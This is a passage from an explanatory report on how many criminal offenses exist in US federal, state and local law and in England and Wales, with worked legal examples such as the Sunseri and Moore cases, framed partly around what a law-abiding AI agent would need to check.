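The order is also meant to make guilt depend more often on what people knew. New criminal regulations should state a mens rea for every element, and any that impose strict liability must go through the White House's review of significant rules. For older regulations, agencies must examine whether they can adopt a default mens rea, but they can adopt one only where their statutes allow it. The order therefore cannot simply remove strict liability from federal regulations.

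### What the agencies listed

The Department of Justice (2026) reported 62 criminal regulatory offenses on April 28, all from two of its components, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The department noted that it mostly enforces statutes and rarely writes regulations, so a low number was to be expected.

The number is probably too low even for this department. The department told its components to prioritize offenses that it had enforced, had threatened to enforce or intended to enforce. If they listed only those, they left out regulations that are still in force but unused, which are the obscure crimes that critics of federal regulation complain about most. The list would then be a poor guide to how much law a strictly compliant agent must check, though it could still be a good guide to what the department is likely to prosecute.

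The two components may also have made a smaller error in the other direction, because they identified regulations that "might be considered" criminal offenses, and some may not qualify. The department sent other agencies guidance and a model spreadsheet in November 2025. Its report does not mention a similar priority in that guidance, so the other agencies' lists may not have the same bias.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its list on May 8 (OCC 2026). It contains only one offense, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026). The offense is the unauthorized disclosure or use of the agency's confidential information, punishable by up to ten years in prison under section 641 of Title 18, the general statute on stealing government property.

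General federal statutes also make it a crime to lie in the reports that national banks file with the agency. If the agency had counted each report separately, much as the 1998 figure included regulations that applied perjury to particular forms, its list would have had more than one entry.

On the same day, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates loans and other financial products, reported dozens of offenses under several consumer protection statutes. Orrick describes a worksheet that lists the required mental state (mens rea), range of penalties and statutory authority for each provision. The CFPB published the worksheet in its *Executive Order 14294 Report*, so a researcher could regroup the entries.

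The Environmental Protection Agency arranged its offenses by statute. The law firm Liskow & Lewis' *EPA Releases Report On Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) names eleven statutes, including the Clean Air Act and the Noise Control Act. Each statute sets the mens rea, or mental state, required for its offenses, and in some cases this is easy for a prosecutor to prove. Beveridge & Diamond's *What the New Executive Order on Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* points out that violating the Clean Water Act through negligence can be a crime, so someone could commit that offense without knowing that anything had gone wrong.

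The Consumer Product Safety Commission holds that only statutes, not its regulations, create criminal penalties, according to PRIA's *CPSC Outlines Criminal Referrals to Curb Overcriminalization in Safety Rules* (2026), a summary by a service that tracks federal rules. The commission therefore planned to list statutes instead of regulations.

Counting only statutes is correct as a description of federal criminal law, but it would make the list much shorter. Reason reports that Mike Chase, who wrote a humorous book about federal crimes, counts selling a tufted mattress without testing it with burning cigarettes as one crime and selling a small ball across state lines without the required warning as another. Both come from product safety rules, so a list of statutes might include neither, even if it included the laws that make both acts criminal.

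| Agency | Number | Unit | Mens rea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 62 | Criminal regulatory offenses from two components | Stated for each offense |
| Comptroller of the Currency | 1 | A regulation on confidential information | Intent |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Dozens | Provisions under consumer protection statutes | Stated for each provision |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Offenses under at least 11 statutes | Violations of regulations, arranged by statute | Set by each statute |
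| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Planned list | Statutes that provide criminal penalties | Planned for each offense, including strict liability |

Other agencies have published lists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission released its report, *Executive Order 14294* (2026), on April 27. The Department of Education's *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulation* (2026) has a table of offenses with their penalties and mens rea. The Department of the Interior, whose rules cover much of what visitors do in national parks, said it would deliver its list by May 9, 2026.

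The order does not require the Office of Management and Budget to add the lists together, and neither the Justice Department's report nor the law firms' summaries give a total for all agencies. A simple sum would mean little, because a statute that covers a thousand rules and a single rule about confidential information would each add one to the total.

The lists could still lead to a better estimate. A researcher could find the regulations that each entry covers and count them all by the same rule. Publishing at least two totals, one for regulations and one for duties, would make sense because they might differ greatly. The researcher would also need to check a sample of unlisted regulations for criminal penalties, as Canaparo and colleagues did with unflagged sections of the United States Code. Otherwise the total would include only the crimes that agencies had remembered or wanted to report.

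The early lists do not disprove the estimate of 300,000. An even split among the 35 agencies named in the Count the Crimes to Cut Act would be about 8,600 offenses per agency, far more than the Justice Department or the Comptroller listed. But neither is typical of the agencies that write the most rules. Environmental and food regulations contain many detailed requirements, and counting each one could produce thousands of offenses from a single agency.

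### How often prosecutors use them

Federal prosecutors filed 219 new "government regulatory" cases in March 2026, according to TRAC's *Government Regulatory Prosecutions for March 2026* (2026). TRAC, the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, obtains case records from the Justice Department under the Freedom of Information Act. The category only roughly matches criminal regulatory offenses, because it also includes crimes that Congress defined by statute, such as money laundering and counterfeiting.

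Of the 219 cases, 187 began in magistrate courts, which handle less serious crimes and the early stages of some felony cases. Speeding was the most common lead charge there, at 37.4 percent of filings (about 70 cases). Another 20.9 percent were brought under a national forest regulation against operating a vehicle in violation of state law, and 12.8 percent were for driving under the influence, under a similar federal rule. The three charges made up about 133 of the 187 cases. The Interior Department, which includes the National Park Service, referred 79 percent of all the regulatory prosecutions that month.

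The district courts handle the more serious cases. TRAC found 44 there in March, including 12 that had moved up from the magistrate courts. Wire fraud was the lead charge in ten of the 44 and money laundering in nine. Every lead charge on TRAC's list for these courts cites a statute in the United States Code rather than a regulation.

A few of those charges could still depend on regulations. Four were for violating export controls, and one was under section 1733, the public lands statute that punishes people for breaking "any such regulation". The lead charge alone does not show which regulation, if any, the defendant broke, so the number of regulatory offenses among the 44 is uncertain.

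The total varies a lot from month to month. March's figure was 140.7 percent higher than February's, which implies about 91 cases in February. TRAC's longer comparisons use a six-month average to smooth this out. By that measure, prosecutions rose 54.9 percent over five years, but fell 9.8 percent when magistrate courts are excluded. The growth was therefore in magistrate courts, which mostly handle traffic and other petty cases.

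The figures also show that the order's general policy is a poor guide to everyday enforcement. The order disfavors criminal enforcement of regulations, especially strict-liability ones, but prosecutions were 28.8 percent higher than a year earlier, and the most common charge in the magistrate courts was speeding, usually a strict-liability offense.

TRAC's data probably miss many minor violations, because park rangers and other federal officers can write tickets that people settle by paying a fine, without a federal prosecutor opening a case. Including those tickets would raise the count, and traffic and recreation would probably make up an even larger share of it.

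At March's rate, prosecutors would file about 2,600 cases a year, fewer than one for every hundred regulations in the 300,000 estimate. At February's rate, they would file about 1,100. In a typical year, no one would be prosecuted under most of the rules that Larkin and Seibler or Chase find absurd, while drivers in national parks would still get speeding charges.

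## Counting crimes in the states, in cities and in other countries

Most American prosecutions are under state law, as Copland, Gorodetski and Reitz note in a 2014 report on Michigan. Counts of state crimes are harder to compare than counts of federal ones, because many cover only the state's penal code, the part of its statutes devoted to crime.

### State counts

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, estimated in 2014 that the state's statutes together contained at least 3,102 crimes: 1,209 felonies and 1,893 misdemeanors. The center reviewed criminal statutes and the state prosecutors' association's warrant manual, and got further information from staff of the Michigan House of Representatives. It is unclear from this description how the center counted a statute that forbids several acts, so its unit may differ from the one behind the federal estimate of 5,199.

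Others have repeated the number without confirming it. The Michigan Legislature wrote in an analysis of a bill on criminal intent that the state "is said to have over three thousand criminal offenses".

Most of Michigan's crimes are outside the penal code. According to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that worked with the Mackinac Center on the report, 48 percent of the felonies and more than 76 percent of the misdemeanors are in other statutes. That comes to about 2,020 crimes, or 65 percent of the total.

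The Mackinac Center also found that 321 of the felonies and 1,120 of the misdemeanors, 46 percent of all the crimes, had no mens rea provision. Courts read a mental element into some of these statutes, but not all. *Overcriminalizing America* (Copland and Mangual 2018) describes a Michigan man, Kenneth Schumacher, who left scrap tires at a facility without knowing that its permit had expired. In 2007 an appeals court upheld his conviction, with a sentence of 270 days in jail and a $10,000 fine.

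Michigan later adopted a default rule on mental states for crimes committed since January 1, 2016. But the Michigan Courts' *Mens Rea Requirements and Selected Defenses* lists several exceptions, including the penal code, the Public Health Code and the Vehicle Code. The rule might help someone in Schumacher's position today, but not an ordinary driver charged under the Vehicle Code. By contrast, Copland and Mangual point out that Kansas's default rule applies only to the criminal code, which probably contains a minority of the state's crimes.

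The Manhattan Institute counted the sections of the penal code in each of four other states and the crimes each legislature had added over six years.

| State and year of the section count | Sections in the penal code | Share of new crimes placed outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, 2016 | 1,232 | 91% |
| Michigan, 2014 | 918 | 73% |
| North Carolina, 2014 | 765 | 55% |
| South Carolina, 2016 | 557 | 86% |
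| Minnesota, 2016 | 327 | 83% |

The section counts are a poor guide to how many crimes a state has. Minnesota's penal code has about a third as many sections as Michigan's, yet Copland and Mangual found that Minnesota created 46 crimes a year and Michigan created 45. Minnesota put most of its new crimes in laws on subjects such as banking, forestry and education. The five states each created an average of 42 crimes a year, before subtracting any they repealed.

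Copland and Mangual compare these codes with the Model Penal Code, a 114-section template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures. An earlier Washington Examiner article by Manhattan Institute researchers, *Overcriminalization is also a problem in the states*, gives 108 sections for the template and 908 instead of 918 for Michigan. These small differences show that even counting numbered sections takes some judgment.

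State statutes, like federal ones, make it a crime to break certain agency rules. A 2010 Oklahoma law on pet breeders, for example, punishes violations of any rule that regulators later adopt under it. Those rules came to more than 43 sections, according to Copland and Mangual.

North Carolina tried to compile an official list that would include such rules. The General Assembly's *An Act to Assist the Criminal Law Recodification Working Group* (2018) required state agencies to list every crime they had defined. Allen explains in *Ordinance Report Requirement* (2019) that counties and municipalities also had to list their criminally enforceable ordinances and describe the conduct each prohibited.

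Few of them did. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank in the state, called the response "underwhelming" and blamed the lack of a penalty for ignoring the request. In 2019 the legislature extended the deadline for local governments and exempted some of them. Any others that failed to report would lose the power to create new crimes for two years.

### What a city adds

The United States has nearly 40,000 local governments, and even a small village may be able to punish people with months in jail. For *Local Offenses* (2020), Fissell read a large number of local criminal codes and found that many of the offenses, perhaps most, did not state a mental element. Fissell avoided statistical claims because generalizing about so many governments from the codes of a few is risky.

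Some of the offenses are very broad. Greenfield, Missouri, makes it illegal to throw "rocks or any other substance or material" at anyone in the municipality. Read literally, this covers a snowball fight. In Omaha, Nebraska, an owner can be guilty of failing to confine a dangerous dog without knowing that the dog was dangerous. Courts there upheld a sentence of six months in jail and six months' probation for that offense.

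A city ordinance can change the law for residents even when the state already has a similar crime. Kansas City, Missouri, made it a misdemeanor to "hinder, obstruct, molest, resist or otherwise interfere with" a police officer on duty, while the similar state offense applied only to willful interference. When police came to a woman's home without a warrant to arrest her teenage son for cursing at them, she locked the door, believing she had a right to keep them out. Under the state offense she could have argued that she had not acted willfully, but the Supreme Court of Missouri held in 1975 that the city's offense did not allow that argument.

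| Act in Kansas City | State offense | City offense |
|---|---|---|
| A man blocks an arrest that he knows to be lawful | Guilty | Guilty |
| A woman locks her door, believing that the police have no right to enter | Can argue that she did not act willfully | Cannot use that argument |
| A pedestrian wearing headphones steps into the path of officers chasing a suspect | Not guilty, since the interference was not willful | Possibly guilty on the wording alone |

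The ordinance adds one to a count of offenses. It expands the range of criminal conduct only in the case of the other two, because state law already covers the man who blocks the arrest. Cities can generally add to state criminal law but can't repeal it, so each layer of government can only add to a resident's legal duties.

Many local ordinances carry only a civil fine and do not belong in a count of crimes, but this varies by state. In North Carolina in 2018, violating most local ordinances was a state misdemeanor, according to Copland and Mangual, so each new ordinance usually created a new crime.

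### The offenses that apply to one person

An adult in Lansing, Michigan, is subject to federal law, Michigan law and the ordinances of her city and county. Fissell's survey doesn't include totals for individual cities, so the table's rough count of the offenses that apply to her includes an assumed 150 criminal ordinances each for the city and the county.

| Source of law | Offenses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
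| Federal statutes | 5,199 | Estimate for 2019 |
| Michigan statutes | 3,102 | Minimum for 2014 |
| City and county ordinances | 300 | Assumed for illustration |
| **Total** | **8,601** | Statutes and ordinances only |

The total could easily be off by a thousand or more. Replacing 5,199 with the federal estimates based on other averages per section, about 4,600 and 7,100, gives a total of roughly 8,000 to 10,500. The Michigan figure is also old. If the state had kept adding 45 crimes a year until 2026 without repealing any, it would now have about 3,640. Tripling the assumed number of ordinances would add only 600.

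The table leaves out regulations, which are the largest uncertainty. If the estimate of 300,000 federal regulations with criminal penalties were right, they would outnumber everything in the table by about 35 to 1. State agency rules would add more.

Adding up the crimes of all fifty states overstates the number an American might commit. If every state had as many crimes as Michigan, the total would be about 155,000, but the woman in Lansing would be subject to only 3,102 of them. Including local governments makes the error far worse. If 40,000 local governments had 150 offenses each, the total would be 6 million, of which 300 would apply to her.

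Which state's laws apply to her usually depends on where she acts, not where she lives. If she drives to Chicago, Illinois law applies instead of Michigan law while she is there, and federal law stays the same. A few acts, such as a fraudulent phone call from one state to another, can fall under two states' laws at once.

An AI agent with users across the country, by contrast, would need access to the law of every state and a great many cities, so the national sum is a fair measure of how much law it has to be able to look up. For any single task, though, it would usually have to check only the laws that apply in one or two places. Finding out which places could be a problem, because a user who asks for help with a dog or a yard sale may not mention the city.

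The figure of 8,601 also counts some conduct more than once. Carolina Journal reports that North Carolina has a general crime of larceny, which covers all theft of personal property, and separate crimes of stealing dairy crates, motor fuel, political signs, ginseng, pine needles and straw.

### England and Wales

The UK government does not know how many crimes there are in England and Wales either. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2004, a minister replied that "no attempt is made to keep track of the total number", according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament.

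The best-known total comes from JUSTICE, a law reform organization. In 1980 it found 7,208 offenses in a reference book for magistrates, the judges who deal with less serious cases (Chalmers 2014, *Frenzied Law Making*). The book covered only offenses common enough for magistrates to need a guide to them, and left out common-law crimes and local legislation. In 2008 Chalmers and Fiona Leverick added to that figure about 3,000 offenses that the government had reportedly created since 1997, and suggested that there were probably more than 10,000.

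That addition doesn't subtract offenses that were later repealed. Chalmers and Leverick later found that about 60 percent of the offenses created in the first year of the Labour government elected in 1997 were no longer in force by 2011. Regulators often replace one set of rules with another, which creates new offenses and removes old ones. The omissions from the magistrates' book lower the total, so 10,000 could be too high or too low.

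The Glasgow researchers have better data on how many offenses governments create. They read every act of Parliament and every statutory instrument, the British equivalent of an agency regulation, from four separate years. *Patterns of Criminalisation*, by Ainsley, Chalmers and Leverick, counts each "clear and distinct act or omission" with its own punishment as a separate offense. This divides the law more finely than Baker's criteria, which count several non-traditional crimes in one section as one. When in doubt, the researchers chose the lower count.

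| Sample year | New offenses, whole UK | New offenses applying to England | Share aimed at people in a special capacity (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–52 | 863 | 786 | 81% |
| 1997–98 | 1,395 | 1,235 | 98% |
| 2010–11 | 1,760 | 634 | 89% |
| 2014 | 2,106 | 1,056 | 91% |

The column for the whole United Kingdom appears to show steady growth, but much of that growth is duplication. After powers moved to governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, those governments often made their own versions of the same rules. In 2014, three sets of regulations on the slaughter of animals, for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, created 888 offenses in total, and the Welsh set never came into force. The column for England excludes most of the duplication and shows no steady trend. Without the slaughter rules, the English figure for 2014 would be below 800, about the same as in 1951.

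The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010) gives a more dramatic picture, but it relies on page counts, which are a poor measure of how many crimes Parliament and ministers created. The commission, a public body that recommends legal reforms, found that offenses from 1351 to 1988 took up 1,382 pages in the criminal law volumes of a standard collection of statutes, and those from 1989 to 2008 took up 3,746. Chalmers calls the comparison misleading because those volumes are mostly about criminal procedure, and new statutes replace old ones in any such collection. In his own count of one year's offenses, only 23 of 1,702 belonged under the heading of general criminal law.

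Official figures are much lower than the Glasgow ones. The Ministry of Justice's *New Criminal Offences* counted 712 new offenses in the year to May 2010, 292 in the year to May 2012, 327 in the year to May 2013 and 280 in the year to May 2014. Of those 280, 62 were identical to offenses repealed at the same time and 35 were amended versions of old ones, so about a third were not really new prohibitions. The ministry's year overlaps with the Glasgow sample for 2014 by only five months, which partly explains the gap between 280 and 1,056. Different counting rules probably explain some of it too.

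The last column of the table matters most for an ordinary person. Someone acts in a special capacity if they hold a license, run a certain kind of business, or do something else that most people never do. A 2014 offense applies to anyone in charge of the carcass of a llama or similar animal who suspects tuberculosis and fails to report it. Another, from 1998, can be committed only by one local council in Wales. Chalmers and Leverick (2015), in *Think governments are creating more criminal offences than ever before*, conclude that the large totals do not mean that everyone is at daily risk of committing thousands of crimes.

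Driving a motor vehicle counts as a special capacity, and almost three quarters of British adults have a driving license. But only 11 of the 2,106 offenses created in 2014 concerned roads, railways and transport, so offenses that apply to drivers make up little of the 91 percent.

These percentages don't directly apply to the Lansing total because they describe newly created offenses, mostly in regulations. Her total consists mainly of statutes and includes old crimes, such as theft and assault, that apply to everyone. The share of her 8,601 offenses that she could realistically commit is probably higher than 9 percent, though still likely a minority.

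### Whether the number of offenses matters

The Law Commission doubts that anyone can say how many offenses would be too many. A legislature that divides murder into two degrees adds an offense without prohibiting anything new. Replacing dozens of precise offenses with one vague crime of public nuisance would lower the count but make it harder for people to know what was illegal. A short code can still be strict, as the Greenfield ordinance on throwing things shows.

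A longer list of offenses does not necessarily lead to more prosecutions, either. The commission reports that the number of defendants in magistrates' courts fell from 2 million in 1997 to 1.6 million in 2008, while the government was creating thousands of offenses. An offense of employing illegal migrant workers led to about one prosecution a year from 1998 to 2004. In Scotland, Chalmers examined the list of codes that officials use to record criminal charges, which was first compiled from charges that prosecutors had recently brought. The list had 5,533 codes in June 2013, and it looked much more like what the public would call crime than the statute book does.

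Those who think the number does matter often worry about the power it gives officials. Fissell quotes the legal scholar William Stuntz, who argued that when criminal law is broad, police and prosecutors decide what the law is in practice. Overlapping offenses add to this power by letting prosecutors choose the charge that is easiest to prove, as in Kansas City, or the one with the penalty they prefer. The Law Commission notes that fraud under Britain's Fraud Act 2006 carries up to ten years in prison, while many regulatory schemes have their own fraud offenses with much lower maximums. Two people who commit nearly identical frauds can therefore face very different sentences.

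Police also gain choices. Fissell mentions a case in which officers arrested a man under a local ban on cycling on the sidewalk and found a gun. The man received fifteen years for possessing it illegally, and prosecutors never pursued the cycling charge. Chalmers thinks critics have exaggerated the growth of the criminal law, but he accepts part of this concern. He warns that rarely enforced offenses can lead to arbitrary prosecutions and that fear of them may change people's behavior.

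The two sides mostly disagree about what the number of offenses should be used to show. It is better evidence of how much choice officials have than of how often people break the law. A strictly compliant agent ignores officials' choices, so an offense that exactly duplicates another would not change what it refuses to do. For example, it would refuse to help steal ginseng whether North Carolina had one larceny offense or seven. An overlapping offense that leaves out an element of the existing one, as the Kansas City ordinance did, could make the agent refuse more.

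Specialized offenses could matter more for an agent than for the average person, because people use agents at work. An agent that schedules work in a slaughterhouse, for example, would have to deal with hundreds of offenses that its users outside the industry could never commit.

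## Checking whether an everyday act is a crime

Checking whether a particular act is a crime means comparing the facts with each element of the offense in the text of the law. A count of offenses, even a perfect one, cannot replace that comparison. Several acts that people cite as everyday crimes are lawful, and a few that look harmless are crimes.

### The procedure

1. Find the prohibition. It may be in a statute, a regulation or a notice that a local official has issued.
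2. Confirm that the penalty is criminal. The penalty is often in a different section from the prohibition.
3. List the elements and compare each one with the facts.
4. Look for definitions and exceptions. Ordinary words such as "deliver" can have special meanings, and an exception may be many pages away from the rule it limits.
5. Establish the mens rea, and check which elements it applies to.
6. Check the jurisdictional condition, the fact that brings the act under this government's law. For many federal crimes it is a place, such as a national park, or a connection to interstate commerce.
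7. Look for court rulings on any disputed words. Courts often narrow a criminal statute, but sometimes they refuse to.

An act that fails one of these steps is not that crime, but it may still be another. So it is harder to show that an act is lawful than that it is a crime, because one offense is enough to make it criminal.

The result falls into one of four classes:

- Clearly a crime: the facts meet every element, and nobody has a serious argument to the contrary.
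- Arguably a crime: lawyers could reasonably disagree about at least one element.
- Civil violation only: the act breaks a rule or a contract, but the worst legal result is a civil penalty or a lawsuit.
- Lawful: no rule forbids the act.

An act's class doesn't depend on how often prosecutors bring charges for it, so an offense they haven't charged in fifty years can still be clearly a crime.

The table applies the procedure to eight acts.

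| Act | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing a spouse a prescribed painkiller | Lawful | The definition of "ultimate user" |
| Keeping a blue jay feather | Clearly a crime | The lack of a mens rea requirement |
| Telling a customs officer that a bag contains no fruit when it does | Clearly or arguably a crime | Whether the traveler knew that lying was illegal |
| Downloading one album without paying | Civil violation only | A $1,000 threshold |
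| Driving slightly over the speed limit | A crime in Texas, a civil violation in Michigan | The type of penalty |
| Lying about one's age on a dating site | Civil violation only | A Supreme Court ruling |
| Sending a personal email from a work computer, against company policy | Civil violation only | The same ruling |
| Using a friend's streaming password | Arguably a crime | Who has the power to authorize access |

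### A painkiller for a spouse

Douglas Husak, a Rutgers philosopher who writes about criminal law, gives the example of a patient whose spouse brings him his prescribed Vicodin, an opioid painkiller, in bed. Greenberg (2014), in *Watch out, 70% of us have done something that could put us in jail*, quotes Husak's conclusion that "your spouse is dispensing a controlled substance without a license".

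Section 841 of Title 21 makes it a crime to knowingly distribute or dispense a controlled substance except as the Controlled Substances Act authorizes. Under the act's definitions in section 802, to "deliver" a drug means to transfer it, so handing over a pill probably counts. Husak also has some basis for calling this dispensing, because that term covers delivery to an ultimate user under a practitioner's lawful order.

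But an "ultimate user" is someone who has lawfully obtained a drug and possesses it for their own use "or for the use of a member of his household". A wife who collects her husband's prescription from the pharmacy fits this definition well. If he collected it himself and she only fetches it from the bathroom, she has still obtained it lawfully. Section 822 allows ultimate users to possess controlled substances without registering with the government, which is the license Husak says the spouse lacks.

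Husak's example is lawful. Although section 822 lets her possess the pills and doesn't mention handing them over, it makes little sense to read it as excluding that. The point of holding a drug for a relative's use is to give it to the relative.

Small changes to the facts can change the answer. If a woman collects the Vicodin for her father, who lives across town, she arguably commits a crime. He is not a member of her household, so the definition does not cover her, and she would have to argue that the prescription itself authorizes the delivery. If her father then gives a spare pill to a neighbor with a sore back, he clearly commits a crime.

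### A feather from the lawn

A boy finds a blue jay feather on the lawn, and his mother puts it in a vase. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act prohibits possessing any part of a migratory bird unless federal regulations permit it. A separate section makes violations a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in prison and a $15,000 fine. The government's list of protected birds has more than a thousand species, including some, such as cardinals, that usually don't migrate.

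The misdemeanor provision does not mention a mental state, and courts have generally treated it as a strict-liability offense. The mother has therefore committed a crime even if she didn't know that the law protects blue jays, and even though the bird dropped the feather naturally.

Keeping the feather would be legal if it came from a pigeon, a starling or a house sparrow, because those species are not on the list. The regulations also allow hunters to keep feathers from ducks they have legally shot. Whether keeping a feather is a crime therefore depends on which bird it came from and how the person got it.

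### A lie to a customs officer

A traveler tells a customs officer that she has no fruit, although she remembers the apple in her bag. Section 1001 of Title 18 applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement doesn't have to be in writing or under oath. The usual maximum is five years in prison, so the offense is a felony.

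A false statement is material if it could influence the official's decision. The lie about the apple is material because the truth would probably have led the officer to inspect the bag. If she told the same officer that she enjoyed a flight she hated, that lie would not be material.

Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" in this section means that the speaker knew lying was unlawful. A traveler who signed a declaration form with a warning about false statements would struggle to deny knowing that. If she instead lied in answer to a quick spoken question, her denial might be more believable, so that lie is only arguably a crime. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected an exception to the section for people who simply deny wrongdoing.

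### An album and a speed limit

Bennett Capers, one of the law professors Greenberg consulted, included "illegal downloads" among the crimes that some people commit without thinking. Most personal downloading does not meet the elements of a crime. Copyright owners can sue anyone who infringes their rights, but section 506 of Title 17 makes infringement criminal only if it is willful and meets one of three further conditions:

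- The person did it for commercial advantage or private financial gain.
- The person copied or distributed works with a total retail value of more than $1,000 within 180 days.
- The person put a work intended for commercial release on a public computer network, and knew or should have known that it was intended for release.

A student who downloads a $15 album for herself commits a civil violation. She would have to download 67 of them in 180 days to pass the $1,000 criminal threshold. If she trades albums with other people, she may commit a crime below that threshold, because the law defines financial gain to include receiving other copyrighted works. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that recording a television program to watch later was generally fair use, which is not even a civil violation.

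Whether speeding is a crime depends on the state. In Texas, ordinary speeding is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $200. In Michigan, it is a civil infraction, which is not a crime. But on a park road in Michigan's Sleeping Bear Dunes National Lakeshore, which is federal land, speeding is a federal crime because it violates a National Park Service regulation that carries up to six months in prison.

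### Breaking a website's terms

A man understates his age by five years in his dating profile, which the site's terms forbid. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. The act covers at least every computer that connects to the internet. The penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison.

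In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeds authorized access". Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a license plate for a man who offered him about $5,000, knowing that department policy prohibited this. The Court held that he had not violated this provision, which covers entering files, folders or databases that are off-limits to the user. Because he was allowed into the database, his improper motive did not make the search a violation.

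The Supreme Court rejected the government's reading partly because it would have criminalized a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". An employee who sent a personal email from a work computer could have been a criminal if company policy allowed only business use. Under the ruling, the employee has broken a workplace rule, and the man on the dating site has broken a contract.

The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who says the ruling's new test requires a person to bypass a closed gate. The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate, or whether a written rule can too. If a written rule is enough, a 16-year-old who joins an adults-only site might be committing a crime. So might someone whose AI agent collects information from a site whose terms ban all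 automated visitors.

The Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual last updated in May 2022, rules out charges based solely on breaking the terms of a website open to the public. It mentions embellished dating profiles and employees who check sports scores at work. This policy lowers the risk of prosecution but doesn't change which acts are crimes. It gives defendants no enforceable rights, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

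Sharing a streaming password is harder to classify. Fawbush writes in *Do People Really Commit Three Felonies Per Day?* that an aggressive reading of the statute could cover it, but that nobody has ever faced charges for sharing a personal streaming password. The department's policy allows charges for entering another person's account without authorization. A friend who borrows a password has the account holder's permission but not the company's, and it is unclear whose permission counts.

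### Michelino Sunseri's shortcut

On September 2, 2024, Michelino Sunseri tried to set a record for running up and down the Grand Teton in Wyoming. On the way down he left the official trail and took an old path that cut off a switchback, a sharp bend in a zigzagging trail. The offense was a misdemeanor punishable by a $5,000 fine or six months in jail, according to Buckrail's *Michelino Sunseri, Grand Teton speed runner, receives presidential pardon* (2025).

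*United States v. Sunseri* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, shows how many layers a federal prohibition can have. The charge was under a regulation, section 2.1(b) of Title 36. The court explained that this regulation lets a park's superintendent restrict shortcuts but does not itself ban them. Grand Teton's superintendent banned them on page 22 of the park's 2024 annual list of rules.

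Four of the eight elements the judge listed concerned the restriction and how the park adopted it, rather than what Sunseri did. Prosecutors had to prove, for example, that the superintendent had given written reasons for the restriction and that the park had told the public about it. Sunseri argued that the notice was inadequate. Reason's *Trump Pardons Mountain Runner Michelino Sunseri* (2025) supports his argument, describing the two signs on the path as small and ambiguous. One read "closed for regrowth" and the other "short cutting causes erosion". The judge also considered the park's map, newspaper, website and trailhead sign, and found the notice sufficient.

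Finally, Sunseri argued that he had no criminal intent. The judge accepted that he apparently did not know the shortcut was illegal, but found him guilty on September 2, 2025, because the regulation has no mens rea element and a conviction required only that he took the path voluntarily.

The case is good evidence that someone can commit a federal crime without knowing it, but weaker evidence that hikers do so by accident. Sunseri had climbed the mountain 43 times in four years, a friend had advised him against the shortcut, and he described his route as "cutting the switchbacks".

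Reason also points out that six of the seven previous record holders had used the path. But the court found that the park did not adopt the restriction until 2022, so earlier runners may not have broken this rule, and their use of the path may not be evidence of selective enforcement.

The ranger who cited Sunseri testified that Sunseri's social media posts made the case more useful as a deterrent. Buckrail reports that the Park Service tried to withdraw in May 2025, citing overcriminalization, but the Justice Department went ahead. His lawyers told Newsday (2025) that after the verdict, prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal if he did 60 hours of community service and took a course on wilderness stewardship. President Trump pardoned him on November 7, before he was sentenced, according to the Justice Department's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*. The text of the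 rule clearly covered what Sunseri did, though officials disagreed about whether the case was worth bringing.

### John Moore and Tanner Mansell's fishing line

John Moore and Tanner Mansell took tourists to swim with sharks off Jupiter, Florida. In August 2020 they found a long fishing line with sharks on its hooks and assumed it was illegal. They cut the sharks free and hauled in the line with help from their customers, and Moore called a state wildlife officer to report it. The line belonged to a boat with a federal permit for shark research.

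Prosecutors charged both men under section 661 of Title 18, which applies to anyone who takes another person's property "with intent to steal or purloin" in certain places under federal control, including some waters. The maximum sentence was five years in prison because the gear was worth more than $1,000. The jury deliberated for two days, longer than it had taken to hear the evidence, and at one point reported that it could not agree. It eventually convicted both men, and the judge gave them a year of probation.

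Their appeal concerned only the meaning of "steal", which they argued requires an intent to benefit oneself or someone else. Wilson (2024) rejected this argument in *United States v. Moore*, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Intending to deprive the owner of the property is enough, even if the taker gains nothing.

The ruling does not establish that everyone who removes fishing gear in good faith commits theft. The court noted that nobody had asked it to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. The jury convicted the men even though the trial judge had told it about the defense's theory that they acted without any "bad purpose to disobey or disregard the law". Based on the text of the statute alone, their conduct was arguably a crime.

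Judge Barbara Lagoa agreed with the result but strongly criticized the decision to prosecute. She wrote that, under the government's theory, a man who takes a robber's gun and gives it to the police has committed a felony, because he meant to deprive the robber of the gun. The comparison is imperfect, since the man could claim that he was defending another person. She also noted that an honest mistake about the facts can show that someone lacked the required mental state, which gives Moore and Mansell a better argument than Sunseri, who was mistaken only about the law.

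In *Jupiter Shark Diving Crew Convicted for Stealing Fishing Gear*, however, prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida describe a crew that "took a pause between dives to steal". On May 22, 2025, Litwin, Dopico and Adler (2025), in *Moore and Mansell v. United States*, asked the Supreme Court to consider whether a person's reason for taking property matters under section 661. President Trump pardoned Moore and Mansell six days later. The pardons did not change the Eleventh Circuit's interpretation of the section, which still binds federal trial courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

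### Common errors

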